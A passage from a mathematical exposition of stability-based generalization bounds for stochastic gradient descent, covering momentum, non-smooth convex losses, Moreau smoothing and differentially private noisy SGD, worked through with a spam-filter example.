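where e is Euler's number and the sum adds the training losses along the run. With β = 1/4 and L = 1, as in the spam filter, this improves on (2LηT/n)² after one pass only if the average training loss along the run is below about 0.25. For T = n/10 it has to be below 0.035, whereas the logistic loss starts at 0.69 when w₀ = 0. Short runs fare badly because most of them never draw the replaced example, and squaring gives extra weight to the few that do.

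Smoothness alone does not allow the training loss in this sum to be replaced with the optimisation error, which tends to zero as training succeeds. As the momentum paper explains, the resulting guarantee would beat the known lower bound of order 1/√n for excess population loss. At a minimiser of the training loss in the interior of the domain, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual examples need not be. These bounds also help private training less, because shared noise can keep the training loss high throughout the run, even though it cancels from the distance.

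### Momentum

With momentum, the algorithm keeps a running sum of gradients, vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ with 0 ≤ μ < 1, and steps along vₜ instead of gₜ. The earlier proof no longer works because a momentum step on the same examples can increase the distance between two runs. Attia and Koren constructed a convex, Lipschitz and smooth problem on which γ grows at least exponentially with T for Nesterov's accelerated full-batch method, a variant in which μ rises towards 1.

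*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* proves that on-average stability is much better behaved. For any fixed μ and a sufficiently small step size, the mean squared distance is at most

(2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ)³ + T/((1 − μ)²n)) · (8eβη²/n) · Σₜ E[F_S(wₜ)].

Setting μ = 0 recovers the bound for plain SGD. According to the paper, momentum increases the distance by a factor of at most order (1 − μ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 when μ = 0.9.

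Much of this factor comes from longer steps. Each gradient keeps moving the parameters in later steps, for a total effect equal to a plain step of size η/(1 − μ). If we hold this effective step size fixed instead of η, the first term in the bracket becomes 2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ) and the second becomes T/n, as in plain SGD. Momentum then affects the bound only through the first term, which matters little once the number of passes T/n is well above 1/(1 − μ). The momentum result assumes an unbounded domain, so it does not cover projection.

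### The covariance of the gradients

For losses with curvature, the bound can depend on the variance of the gradients instead of their length. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (Vary, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) studies updates of the form wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜP∇ℓ(wₜ, z), where the matrix P rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Let the matrix Σ bound the covariance of the gradient over random examples. For strongly convex losses, small steps and large enough n, the analysis gives an expected gap of order tr(PΣ)/n, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

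The analysis is difficult because SGD reuses its data. On the first pass, the next example is independent of the current parameters, so its gradient varies around the population gradient with covariance at most Σ. On later passes, the parameters already depend on that example, so earlier analyses usually used the worst-case L. Vary and colleagues show that this dependence adds a term proportional to the squared distance between the two runs. When n is large compared with the condition numbers of the problem, the contraction from strong convexity absorbs this term.

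If P is the inverse of the curvature matrix H, the gap is of order tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n. The trace tr(H⁻¹Σ) is called the effective dimension, and it can be far smaller than d when the gradients vary mainly in directions of high curvature. For the mean-estimation problem in the previous section, H is the identity and Σ is the covariance of the data, so the effective dimension is the total variance V, which agrees with the exact gap of V/n found there. Other choices of P can lose this advantage. The paper describes the optimiser Adam as aiming for roughly P = Σ⁻¹, for which the trace is tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d, the full dimension.

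The curvature can also come from the data. Zhang and colleagues consider linear models, where a single example's loss is flat in every direction except that of its input x. If the inputs together cover their span well, on-average stability is of order 1/n for any T, even with a penalty as small as order 1/n⁴. But their theorem limits the step size to a multiple of the penalty. With the smallest penalty allowed, the ordinary bound 2L²ηT/n is just as good until T reaches order n⁴. The theorem is therefore more informative for larger penalties.

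## The stability constant for non-smooth convex losses

If the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz but not smooth, T steps of size η have a stability constant γ of at most 4L²(η√T + ηT/n). The ηT/n term matches, up to a constant factor, the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for smooth losses. The η√T term is absent from the smooth bound and makes this one larger. It does not shrink as the training set grows, and it is the larger of the two terms unless T exceeds n². Bassily and colleagues proved this bound in 2020, and it was the first non-trivial one for the non-smooth case.

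### How one step separates two points

A convex function has no gradient at a corner, so the algorithm uses a subgradient there. A subgradient of f at w is any vector g with f(u) ≥ f(w) + ⟨g, u − w⟩ for every u. Where f has a gradient, the gradient is the only subgradient. The hinge loss max{0, 1 − w} has a corner at w = 1, where every number from −1 to 0 is a subgradient. Below, ∇f(w) denotes the subgradient the algorithm uses, and its length is at most L.

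With this hinge loss and the spam filter's step size, η ≈ 0.032, a parameter at 1.001 is on the flat side of the corner and does not move, while a parameter at 0.999 is on the slope and moves to 1.031. A step on the same example therefore increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.030. With the absolute value |w|, parameters at 0.001 and −0.001 cross the corner in opposite directions and end 0.062 apart.

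In one dimension, this overshoot cannot build up. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so when both runs step on the same function, their iterates can move farther apart only by crossing, and they then end up at most 2ηL apart. The distance after such a step is therefore at most the larger of the old distance and 2ηL. Only a step on the replaced example can exceed this bound, so with one random example per step, the expected distance stays below 2ηL(1 + T/n).

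In higher dimensions, the difference between the two subgradients can be perpendicular to the line between the two points. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step can then add as much as (2ηL)² to the squared distance between the points, so T such steps can produce a distance of 2ηL√T.

Rounding the parameters can also separate two runs, even on smooth losses. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* proves that γ for SGD with deterministic rounding grows in proportion to T/n in one dimension but can grow as T²/n in two or more.

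### The recurrence for the squared distance

The proof couples the two runs as in the smooth case, so again only the gradient step can separate them. Let fₜ be the average loss over the batch at step t in the run on S, and let f′ₜ be the same for S′. Expanding the square gives

Δₜ₊₁² ≤ Δₜ² + η²‖∇fₜ(wₜ) − ∇f′ₜ(w′ₜ)‖² − 2η⟨∇fₜ(wₜ) − ∇f′ₜ(w′ₜ), wₜ − w′ₜ⟩.

The middle term is at most 4η²L², because each subgradient has length at most L. To bound the last term, we add and subtract ∇f′ₜ(wₜ), which splits the difference of subgradients into two parts.

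1. The part ∇f′ₜ(wₜ) − ∇f′ₜ(w′ₜ) compares the same function at two points. Its inner product with wₜ − w′ₜ is never negative. This property is called monotonicity, and it follows from writing the definition of a subgradient at each of the two points and adding the inequalities. This part can only reduce the distance, so the proof drops it.
2. The part ∇fₜ(wₜ) − ∇f′ₜ(wₜ) compares two functions at the same point. As in the smooth case, its length is at most aₜ = 2Lr/m, where r is the number of times the replaced example occurs in the batch.

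What remains is

Δₜ₊₁² ≤ Δₜ² + 4η²L² + 2ηaₜΔₜ.

Without the term 4η²L², the right side would be at most (Δₜ + ηaₜ)², so the distance would grow by at most ηaₜ per step, as it does for smooth losses. The term appears at every step, even when the batch does not contain the replaced example.

To solve the recurrence, let M be the largest distance during the run and A the sum of all the aₜ. Adding up the inequalities until the step where the distance reaches M gives

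M² ≤ 4η²L²T + 2ηAM.

This is a quadratic inequality in M, and it implies M ≤ 2ηL√T + 2ηA. Bassily and colleagues reach the same bound by induction. Since r has mean m/n, A has mean 2LT/n, so the expected distance is at most

2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

Rounding the first coefficient up to 4 gives a single formula, 4L(η√T + ηT/n), for several versions of the algorithm. Multiplying this formula by L gives the bound on γ. The bound holds for every iterate, and therefore for their average.

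For the spam filter with the hinge loss, L = R = 1, T = 1,000 and η ≈ 0.032, so 2ηL√T is 2. No two points of the domain are more than 2 apart, so the bound is useless. With the logistic loss and the same settings, γ was at most 0.0032.

### Full-batch, random and fixed-order descent

The way the algorithm picks its examples hardly affects the bound once it has passed over the data. Bassily and colleagues compare three versions: the full dataset at each step, one random example per step, and one example per step in a fixed order that repeats on every pass. Their bounds on the distance, for L = R = 1, are:

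| Method | Upper bound for any T | Upper bound on the expected distance | Lower bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 4η√T + 4ηT/n | the same | η√T + ηT/n |
| Random examples | 4η√T + 4ηT/n, with high probability | 4η√T · min{1, T/n} + 4ηT/n | η√T · min{1, T/n} + ηT/n |
| Fixed order | 2η√T + 4ηT/n | 2η√T · min{1, T/n} + 4ηT/n | η√T · min{1, T/n} + ηT/n |

All of these bounds are capped at 2, the diameter of the domain. For the fixed-order method, the first bound holds for every order, and the expected distance is averaged over an order chosen at random before training starts.

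The factor min{1, T/n} tightens the bound for runs shorter than one pass. The two runs are identical until the algorithm first uses the replaced example, and T random draws include that example with probability at most T/n. With one random email per step, n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, that probability is about 0.1, and the bound on the expected distance falls to 0.41. The factor does not help the private spam filter, which uses batches of 158 emails and first draws the replaced one after about 63 steps on average.

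### A problem on which the runs separate

Bassily and colleagues also show that the η√T term is unavoidable in general, by constructing a problem where two runs of gradient descent end about that far apart. Let L = R = 1, and let D be the smaller of T and 1/η². The problem has two kinds of example. An ordinary example has the loss

max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν}

for a tiny ν > 0. A special example has the loss −(w₁ + … + w_D)/K for a huge K. The dataset S′ contains only ordinary examples, and S has one special example in place of an ordinary one. Both runs use the full batch and start exactly at the origin.

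The run on S′ never moves, because the ordinary loss is flat around the origin. In the run on S, the first step raises all D coordinates by the same tiny amount, η/(nK). If ν is smaller than this, every coordinate is now above ν, and all of them tie for the maximum. At a tie, the unit vector along any of the tied coordinates is a subgradient of the maximum. Suppose the algorithm takes the lowest-numbered one, as a routine that returns the first maximum would. The second step then lowers w₁ by almost η, which takes it out of the tie. The third step lowers w₂, the fourth lowers w₃, and so on. With η = 0.1, and leaving out the tiny upward drift, the iterates are

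(0, 0, 0, …), (−0.1, 0, 0, …), (−0.1, −0.1, 0, …), (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, …).

Each step changes a coordinate that is still almost zero, while the iterate's length comes entirely from coordinates that earlier steps changed. The step is therefore orthogonal to the iterate and adds η² to its squared length. After 25 such steps, the run on S is 0.5 from the origin, where the other run still is.

The distance reaches about η√T, half of the first term in 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n, because only one of the two runs has a non-zero subgradient. Averaging the iterates only reduces the length to about η√(T/3), or 58% of the last iterate's, because coordinates that the algorithm lowers early stay low for most of the run. With random examples, the runs do not separate until the algorithm draws the special one, so the lower bound has the factor min{1, T/n} too. The coin example from the previous section gives the ηT/n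 term, since its loss is linear and therefore belongs to this class.

Each step uses a new coordinate until the iterate reaches the edge of the unit ball after 1/η² steps, so the construction needs a dimension of at least min(T, 1/η²). In the spam example, T, 1/η² and the number of features are all 1,000, so the dimension is just large enough. But the construction's loss is a maximum over 1,000 coordinates, not the hinge loss of a single email, so the theorem does not prove that training on the hinge loss is this unstable.

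The construction separates the parameters but barely changes the losses on its own two kinds of example. At the end of the run, the ordinary loss is practically zero at both outputs, and so is the special loss, because K is huge. Uniform stability, however, covers every possible test point. We can add a third kind of example, absent from both datasets, with the loss (w₁ + … + w_D)/√D. Its loss differs between the two outputs by about η√D, so γ is of the same order as the distance between them. This does not show whether the population loss suffers, although *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) constructs a problem on which gradient descent overfits.

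### What happens without an exact starting point

The special example only has to break the symmetry once. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, study this effect by running the same method twice on the same function, from starting points a small distance s apart. For gradient descent on a smooth convex function, the distance between the runs stays of order s. On a non-smooth convex function, it can grow to order s + η√T, however small s is.

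The lower bound depends on where the runs start. If both start from the same random point near the origin instead, the coordinates differ from each other by far more than the special example's tiny push. Both runs then have the same largest coordinate, lower the same coordinates in the same order, and stay close together.

Bassily and colleagues acknowledged that their construction fails under random initialisation. Rotating the function at random does not fix this, because the resulting lower bound is uninformative. They left open whether any lower bound withstands such randomness, and no later answer seems to have appeared. In June 2026, *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* still listed the 2020 bounds, with their condition on the dimension.

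The gap matters for noisy SGD, whose noise breaks ties just as a random start does. The construction does not apply to noisy SGD, although the upper bound does, and enough Gaussian noise can remove the η√T term.

### Why the analysis needs n² steps

A standard choice for SGD is a single pass, T = n, with η = R/(L√n). If SGD starts at the centre of the domain, the expected optimisation error of its averaged iterate is at most R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, which equals LR/√n for this choice of T and η. For smooth losses γ is also about LR/√n, so the expected excess population loss is at most about 2LR/√n, or 0.02 for n = 10,000 and L = R = 1.

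Without smoothness, the bound for full-batch descent with the same settings includes the term 4L²η√T = 4LR. This is twice the largest possible range of the loss over the domain, so the guarantee is vacuous. However, one pass of SGD over fresh examples is known to work well on non-smooth losses. Each step uses an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so a classical argument bounds the excess population loss by LR/√n without using stability.

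The stability argument can recover the rate 1/√n with smaller steps and a longer run. Adding the bound on γ to the optimisation error gives

4L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n + R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

The second and third terms depend on η and T only through the product ηT. Both are of order LR/√n when ηT is of order R√n/L. With this product fixed, the first term is proportional to 1/√T, so taking more, smaller steps reduces it. It reaches order LR/√n when T = n² and η is of order R/(Ln^(3/2)). Bassily and colleagues use η = R/(4Ln^(3/2)), which makes the total about 4LR/√n.

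For 10,000 emails, this guarantees an expected excess population loss of at most about 0.04 after 100 million steps. Each step uses one random email, so the algorithm uses each email about 10,000 times on average.

A varying step size would not reduce the order of T. Suppose the bound is to be at most CLR/√n for some constant C. The optimisation error contains R²/(2Σηₜ), so the sum of the step sizes must be at least R√n/(2CL). The bound on γ contains 4L²√(Σηₜ²), so √(Σηₜ²) must be at most CR/(4L√n). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

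Σηₜ ≤ √T · √(Σηₜ²),

and the three conditions together require T ≥ 4n²/C⁴. For C = 4 and n = 10,000, this is about 1.6 million steps.

Taking more than n² steps does not worsen the rate if η shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Setting η = R√n/(LT) keeps all four terms at order LR/√n or below for every T ≥ n². Bassily and colleagues remark that a constant step size cannot give the optimal rate when T grows faster than n², but this is true only if η shrinks as 1/√(Tn), as in their example.

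Shorter runs can still have a useful guarantee if their training loss is low. After K passes, so that T = Kn, the expected generalization gap is at most 4L²η(√(Kn) + K). For 10,000 emails, ten passes and η = 0.00001, this is 0.013. The general bound on the optimisation error is poor at these settings, but one can measure the training loss and add 0.013. According to Bassily and colleagues, this generalization bound was the first for multi-pass SGD on general non-smooth convex losses that does not grow with the dimension.

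The n² requirement comes from this analysis, not from the learning problem. Without privacy, a single pass of n steps is enough. For private training, Bassily and colleagues ran noisy SGD for n² steps and asked whether a quadratic number of gradient evaluations is necessary. *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps* (2021) gave algorithms that need fewer, at least when the dimension grows with n.

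### Smoothing the loss first

The other remedy is to round off the corners and train on the resulting smooth loss. Bassily and colleagues did this in 2019, before bounds for the non-smooth case existed. They replaced each example's loss f by its Moreau envelope,

f_β(w) = min over v in W of f(v) + (β/2)‖w − v‖².

This function is convex and β-smooth. It never exceeds f, since v = w is one of the choices in the minimum. To see how far below f it can be, consider a point v at distance r from w. The Lipschitz condition gives f(v) ≥ f(w) − Lr, so the expression in the minimum is at least f(w) − Lr + βr²/2. Its smallest value over r is f(w) − L²/(2β), and therefore

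f_β(w) ≤ f(w) ≤ f_β(w) + L²/(2β).

For f(w) = L|w| on the real line, the envelope is the parabola βw²/2 where |w| ≤ L/β. Elsewhere it has constant slope ±L and lies L²/(2β) below f. A larger β gives a better approximation but requires smaller steps, because the smooth analysis applies only when η ≤ 2/β.

The algorithm can take a gradient step on the envelope without computing the envelope. Let p be the point v that attains the minimum, called the proximal point of w. The gradient of the envelope at w is β(w − p), so a gradient step of size 1/β moves w exactly to p. For the hinge loss, this proximal step moves the parameter up as an ordinary step would, but stops at the corner instead of passing it. In the earlier example, the parameter at 0.999 moves to 1 instead of 1.031, and its distance to the other parameter, at 1.001, shrinks from 0.002 to 0.001.

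The 2019 lemma also bounds the envelope's Lipschitz constant by 2L, and the curvature of the penalty (β/2)‖w − v‖² improves this to L. With β = L√n/R, the approximation error is LR/(2√n), and the standard step size R/(L√n) equals 1/β. One pass of proximal steps on random examples then has the guarantee for smooth losses, about 2LR/√n, on the envelope. Adding the approximation error gives about 2.5LR/√n for the original loss. For 10,000 emails this is 0.025 after 10,000 steps, whereas the bound for ordinary subgradient steps was 0.04 after 100 million steps.

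The comparison assumes that proximal steps take little computation. They have simple formulas for the hinge loss and the absolute value. More generally, the loss of a linear model depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩, so the proximal step reduces to a one-dimensional search, at least when the domain constraint does not affect the step.

For an arbitrary convex loss, the algorithm has to solve a d-dimensional minimisation problem for every example it uses. Gradient descent finds the proximal point to within a distance ξ in at most about 8R²/ξ² gradient evaluations. Bassily and colleagues choose ξ so that the error in each gradient is at most L/n. Steps on a smooth loss do not amplify these errors, so in total they add only order ηLT/n to the distance between the runs, which is no larger in order than the existing bound. But when privacy is not the limiting factor, this accuracy requires ξ = 4R/n^(3/2),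 and each proximal step can then take n³/2 gradient evaluations, more than the entire run of n² ordinary steps.

Convolution also smooths a loss, by replacing f(w) with the average of f over random points near w. It avoids the inner minimisation because the algorithm only needs gradients of f at those points. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) uses convolution for user-level privacy, a stricter kind that protects all of one person's examples together. If n people contribute p examples each, the method reaches the optimal excess population loss with at most np(1 + n^(3/8)p^(1/4)ε^(1/4)) gradient evaluations. The only earlier polynomial-time algorithm to do so needed more than (np)³. For the same approximation error, however, the standard bound on convolution's smoothness constant is larger than the Moreau envelope's by a factor of order √d, which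 is a disadvantage in high dimensions.

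## The population-loss guarantee for noisy stochastic gradient descent

For a convex, L-Lipschitz and sufficiently smooth loss, noisy projected SGD can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy and still have an expected excess population loss of at most

10LR · max(1/√n, √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)).

Bassily and colleagues proved this in 2019 by adding the stability constant γ to the optimisation error and choosing η and T to keep the sum small. The first value in the maximum has the best possible order without privacy, so privacy affects the order of the guarantee only when d log(1/δ) exceeds ε²n. For n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, this means at least 543 features.

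### What the noise costs in training

To bound the optimisation error, one follows the distance from the current parameters wₜ to the empirical risk minimiser w_S. Projection cannot increase this distance, because w_S lies in the domain. With batch gradient gₜ and noise Gₜ, each step therefore satisfies

‖wₜ₊₁ − w_S‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w_S‖² − 2η⟨gₜ + Gₜ, wₜ − w_S⟩ + η²‖gₜ + Gₜ‖².

Now take expectations. The noise has mean zero, so it disappears from the inner product. The batch gradient equals the gradient of the training loss on average, and convexity then makes the expected inner product at least E[F_S(wₜ)] − F_S(w_S). In the last term, however, the noise remains, because the expected squared length of gₜ + Gₜ is at most L² + σ²d. Summing over the steps and dividing by 2ηT gives

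optimisation error ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ησ²d/2.

Bassily and colleagues state the last term as ησ²d. Half that is enough for the argument, but the calculations below use their version. The first term holds only if the algorithm starts at the centre of the domain. Their algorithm allows any starting point, but w_S can be 2R away from a point on the edge, which would make this term four times as large.

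The noise increases this bound because it moves wₜ but not w_S. It doesn't increase the stability bound, because the two coupled runs share the same noise and it cancels in their difference.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Adding the stability term L²ηT/n and inserting the privacy noise σ² = 8TL² log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) bounds the expected excess population loss by

R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + 8L²ηT · d log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) + L²ηT/n.

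For a fixed step size, the first term falls as 1/T because a longer run can get further from its starting point. The second term reflects the tendency of steps of size η to overshoot and does not depend on T. The stability term grows in proportion to T. The noise term does too, because keeping the same ε in a longer run requires a larger σ. If σ were fixed, the noise term would not depend on T.

Bassily and colleagues set η = R/(L√T). The first two terms then add up to LR/√T, and the other two grow as √T. They choose

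T = min(n/8, ε²n²/(32d log(1/δ))).

The first value of T limits the stability term, and the second the noise term. With these settings, the four terms add up to at most 7.25LR times the maximum in the theorem, so the stated constant of 10 is larger than needed.

Their proof contains a small slip. The display that combines the terms omits the factor log(1/δ) from the lemma's noise term, 16Td log(1/δ)/(n²ε²). For δ = 10⁻⁸, this makes the term about 18 times too small. The theorem and its choice of T both include the logarithm, so the result is unaffected.

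The smoothness condition comes from the stability proof, which requires η ≤ 2/β. For this step size, β can therefore be at most 2L√T/R. For nonsmooth losses, Bassily and colleagues apply the theorem to the Moreau envelope, which raises the constant from 10 to 24.

### Two worked examples

Two spam filters, one with 100 features and the other with 10,000, are both trained on n = 10,000 emails with L = R = ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

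| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps T | 1,250 | 17 |
| Step size η | 0.028 | 0.24 |
| Batch size m | 141 | 1,213 |
| Typical length of the noise vector | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the start, R²/(2ηT) | 0.0141 | 0.121 |
| Gradient length, ηL²/2 | 0.0141 | 0.121 |
| Noise, ησ²d | 0.0052 | 0.061 |
| Stability, L²ηT/n | 0.0035 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 0.037 | 0.30 |
| Bound stated in the theorem | 0.10 | 0.43 |

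The batch size, m = n√(ε/(4T)), satisfies a condition of the privacy theorem that Bassily and colleagues rely on, and it does not appear in the bound on the loss. The smoothness condition allows β up to 71 in the first example and about 8 in the second. The logistic loss has β = 1/4, far below both limits.

With 100 features, the guarantee is useful. Most of the 0.037 comes from the first two terms, which would be present even without privacy. A longer run would reduce them. With η = R/(L√T), the total is smallest at about 4,000 steps, where it is 0.031. If η can vary separately, the bound approaches 0.022 as the steps get smaller. But the algorithm computes Tm = n√(εT)/2 gradients, so reducing the bound this way requires more computation.

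With 10,000 features, the algorithm has to stop after 17 steps because of the noise, when it has barely moved and γ is tiny. The resulting guarantee of 0.30 is weak, since a filter that ignores the emails and returns w = 0 has an excess logistic loss of at most 0.38 on this domain. To bring the bound back to 0.037, the larger filter would need about 83,000 emails.

The ratio of the noise term to the stability term is 8d log(1/δ)/(nε²) for any η and T. In this example, it passes 1 at 68 features. With more features than that, the privacy noise limits the length of training more than the risk of overfitting does.

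### Why the rate is optimal

Even without privacy, no algorithm can achieve a better rate than 1/√n. Take the coin loss −Lzw again, with w between −R and R, but with a slightly biased coin that shows +1 with probability either 50.25% or 49.75%. The best choice is w = R for the first coin and w = −R for the second, and the wrong choice gives an excess population loss of 0.01LR. After 10,000 tosses, guessing the coin from the majority result is wrong about 31% of the time, and no other rule is more reliable. So every algorithm has an expected excess population loss of about 0.0031LR or more on at least one of the two coins. For general n, a bias that shrinks as 1/√n gives a lower bound of about 0.31LR/√n.

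The second lower bound, of order LR√d/(εn), applies only to private algorithms. If the examples are vectors of length 1 and the loss is −L⟨w, z⟩, the best w points in the direction of their mean. Replacing one example can move the mean of the training set by 2/n in any direction. To hide this change with Gaussian noise, an algorithm needs a standard deviation of order 1/(εn) in each of the d coordinates, which gives a noise vector of length about √d/(εn). Other kinds of noise do not help much, because Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that every private algorithm has an excess training loss of at least order LR√d/(εn) on some dataset.

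That result concerns training loss, and Bassily and colleagues transfer it to population loss by resampling. They draw n examples with replacement from a dataset S and run a private algorithm on them. S then serves as the population, so the algorithm's excess population loss equals its excess training loss on S. If this excess loss were always small, the procedure would contradict the 2014 bound.

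The resampled set may contain several copies of one person's email, which weakens the privacy guarantee. With high probability, it contains at most 4 log(2/δ) copies, or 76 for δ = 10⁻⁸. The lower bound for population loss is therefore weaker by a factor of this size. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, give a slightly tighter version of this reduction. They also prove a converse, that any private algorithm for training loss can be turned into one for population loss with only about 1/√n more error, up to logarithmic factors.

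Both bounds are proportional to L, the largest gradient length any example can produce, even if few examples produce gradients that long. Recent work instead assumes a bound on a moment of the gradient length. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, finds the optimal rate for δ = 0 under this assumption, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) does so for user-level privacy.

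### Stability against speed

A faster optimiser cannot beat the 1/√n rate either. The expected excess population loss is at most γ plus the expected optimisation error, and for every algorithm some distribution makes the excess loss at least of order 1/√n. Therefore, in the worst case over losses and distributions,

γ + optimisation error ≥ a/√n,

where a depends only on the class of losses. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, state this for any iterative algorithm at any step. For strongly convex, smooth losses, the right side is of order 1/n.

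They use the inequality to limit how fast a stable algorithm can converge. Suppose that γ is at most s(T)/n for some function s. The optimisation error is then at least a/√n − s(T)/n. If the algorithm's worst-case optimisation error does not depend on n, we may choose the n that makes this lower bound largest, which gives

optimisation error ≥ a²/(4s(T)).

For gradient descent with a constant step size on smooth convex losses, s(T) is proportional to T, so the error cannot fall faster than 1/T, which is the known rate for this method. With a step size η proportional to 1/√T, as in noisy SGD, s(T) grows as √T, so the error cannot fall faster than 1/√T.

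Nesterov's accelerated method has an optimisation error of order 1/T², so its s(T) must grow at least as fast as T². Chen and colleagues proved that T² is enough for quadratic losses and conjectured the same for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren disproved the conjecture with their exponential lower bound, which shows that γ can reach a constant size after only about log n steps. They left open whether some other method combines the 1/T² rate with a stability constant that grows only polynomially.

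Faster convergence can still reduce computation. On quadratic losses, ignoring constants, the sum T/n + 1/T for gradient descent is smallest at T = √n, and the sum T²/n + 1/T² for the accelerated method is smallest at T = n^(1/4). Both sums are then of order 1/√n, but for n = 10,000 gradient descent takes 100 full-batch steps and the accelerated method takes 10. For SGD with a constant amount of momentum, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* also proves an excess population loss of order 1/√n.

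An algorithm can also be too stable to learn. Suppose it estimates the mean of n numbers between −1 and 1. If replacing one number moves the estimate by at most c, replacing all of them moves it by at most cn. An accurate estimate must move by about 2 when the data change from all −1s to all 1s, so c must be at least about 2/n, which the sample mean achieves. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) study such limits systematically in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*. For bounded data, they find that a given accuracy limits stability to roughly the same degree whether stability is measured by the worst case over the replaced example or by an average. For heavy-tailed data, the two limits differ.

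### Reaching the rate with fewer gradients

The 2019 algorithm computes about 177,000 gradients in the example with 100 features, or 18 for each email. Ignoring ε and logarithms, its settings require min(n^(3/2), n²/√d) gradients. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020), Feldman, Koren and Talwar reduced this to min(n, n²/d) under a similar smoothness condition, so one pass over the data is enough. Both of their algorithms minimise the population loss directly instead of through the training loss.

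Snowball-SGD is noisy SGD with growing batches. The algorithm releases only its last iterate, so the noise from later steps helps hide the examples used earlier. Little noise is added after the last examples are used, so the algorithm puts those examples in larger batches, where each has less weight. Feldman and colleagues show that releasing the average of the iterates instead can destroy this protection.

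The other algorithm uses localization. It runs ordinary SGD on part of the data without adding noise to the gradients. By argument stability, replacing one example moves the output by a distance of order R/√n, so adding Gaussian noise once to the output makes it private. This noise can be large, because the output only needs to be closer to a good solution than the starting point was. The algorithm then repeats this on fresh data within a smaller radius. A logarithmic number of rounds is enough, and the result generalizes because each round uses fresh data.

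For smooth losses, this number of gradients is close to optimal. Menart and Nikolov show that, for L = R = 1 and ignoring logarithms, any private algorithm with excess training loss α needs at least about √d/α + min(1/α², n) gradients. The smallest α that privacy allows is about √d/n, which makes the first term alone about n.

Non-smooth losses require more gradient evaluations than smooth ones, and the minimum number is unknown. The 2019 algorithm with approximate proximal steps needs about n^(9/2) gradients. Feldman and colleagues reduced this to n² by localising with a regularised minimiser, and noisy SGD without smoothing later achieved the same n². In 2021, *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps* gave an algorithm that needs min(n^(5/4)d^(1/8), n^(3/2)/d^(1/8)), and Asi and colleagues independently achieved min(n^(3/2),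 n²/√d).

Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023), in *ReSQueing Parallel and Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, improved on both in low and moderate dimensions. They smooth the loss by convolution with a Gaussian and minimise it over a sequence of small balls. Within each ball, they reweight gradients sampled around the centre to estimate the smoothed gradient at other points. The best known costs, for constant ε and ignoring logarithms, are:

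| Dimension | Gradients for non-smooth losses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ √n | n | Carmon and colleagues |
| √n ≤ d ≤ n | (nd)^(2/3) | Carmon and colleagues |
| n ≤ d ≤ n^(4/3) | n^(4/3) | Carmon and colleagues |
| d ≥ n^(4/3) | n²/√d | Asi and colleagues |

Menart and Nikolov still gave these gradient counts as the best known in November 2025, and no improvement seems to have appeared in 2026. *Private Geometric Median in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) likewise lists √n ≳ d as the only non-smooth case where the number of gradients is nearly linear. For 10,000 emails, the formulas give about 10,000 gradients with 100 features and 215,000 with 10,000 features.

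The logarithms matter at this scale, however. The privacy term in Carmon and colleagues' loss guarantee contains the extra factor log n · log^(3/2)(n/δ), which is about 1,300 for n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸. With 100 features, that term is about 5.7LR before any constant, which exceeds the range of the loss. Their near-linear computation therefore comes with no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

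In the highest dimensions, methods like noisy SGD cannot use many fewer than n²/√d gradients. Menart and Nikolov consider any optimiser that receives information about each batch of gradients only through a private message. Their hard loss contains about 1/α² hidden random vectors, and the optimiser has to learn about d bits on each of them. If a vector accounts for r of the gradients in a batch, a private message about the batch reveals at most order r² bits about that vector. The most efficient way to learn d bits is therefore to compute about √d such gradients in one batch, which takes about √d/α² gradients for all the vectors. With α = √d/n, this is n²/√d. The lower bound does not cover private algorithms that use exact gradients internally and add noise only to their output, so an algorithm of that kind could still be faster.

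## Stability that comes from the noise itself

Noise can make an algorithm stable even when coupling gives no useful bound. If every step adds enough noise, the parameters trained on S and those trained on S′ have almost the same distribution, so their expected losses on any test point are almost equal. For T steps of full-batch noisy descent, this argument gives γ ≤ BL√T/(nσ). The loss must have a range of at most B and gradients of norm at most L, but it can be non-convex and non-smooth.

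### Comparing two distributions

In the coupling proofs, both runs had the same noise, which cancelled. Here the noise stays in the comparison. Suppose the runs on S and S′ have reached the same point w. Before projection, the next iterate is Gaussian in both runs, with standard deviation ησ in each coordinate. Its mean is w − η∇F_S(w) in the run on S and w − η∇F_S′(w) in the run on S′. The two training losses differ in one example out of n, so the means are at most 2Lη/n apart.

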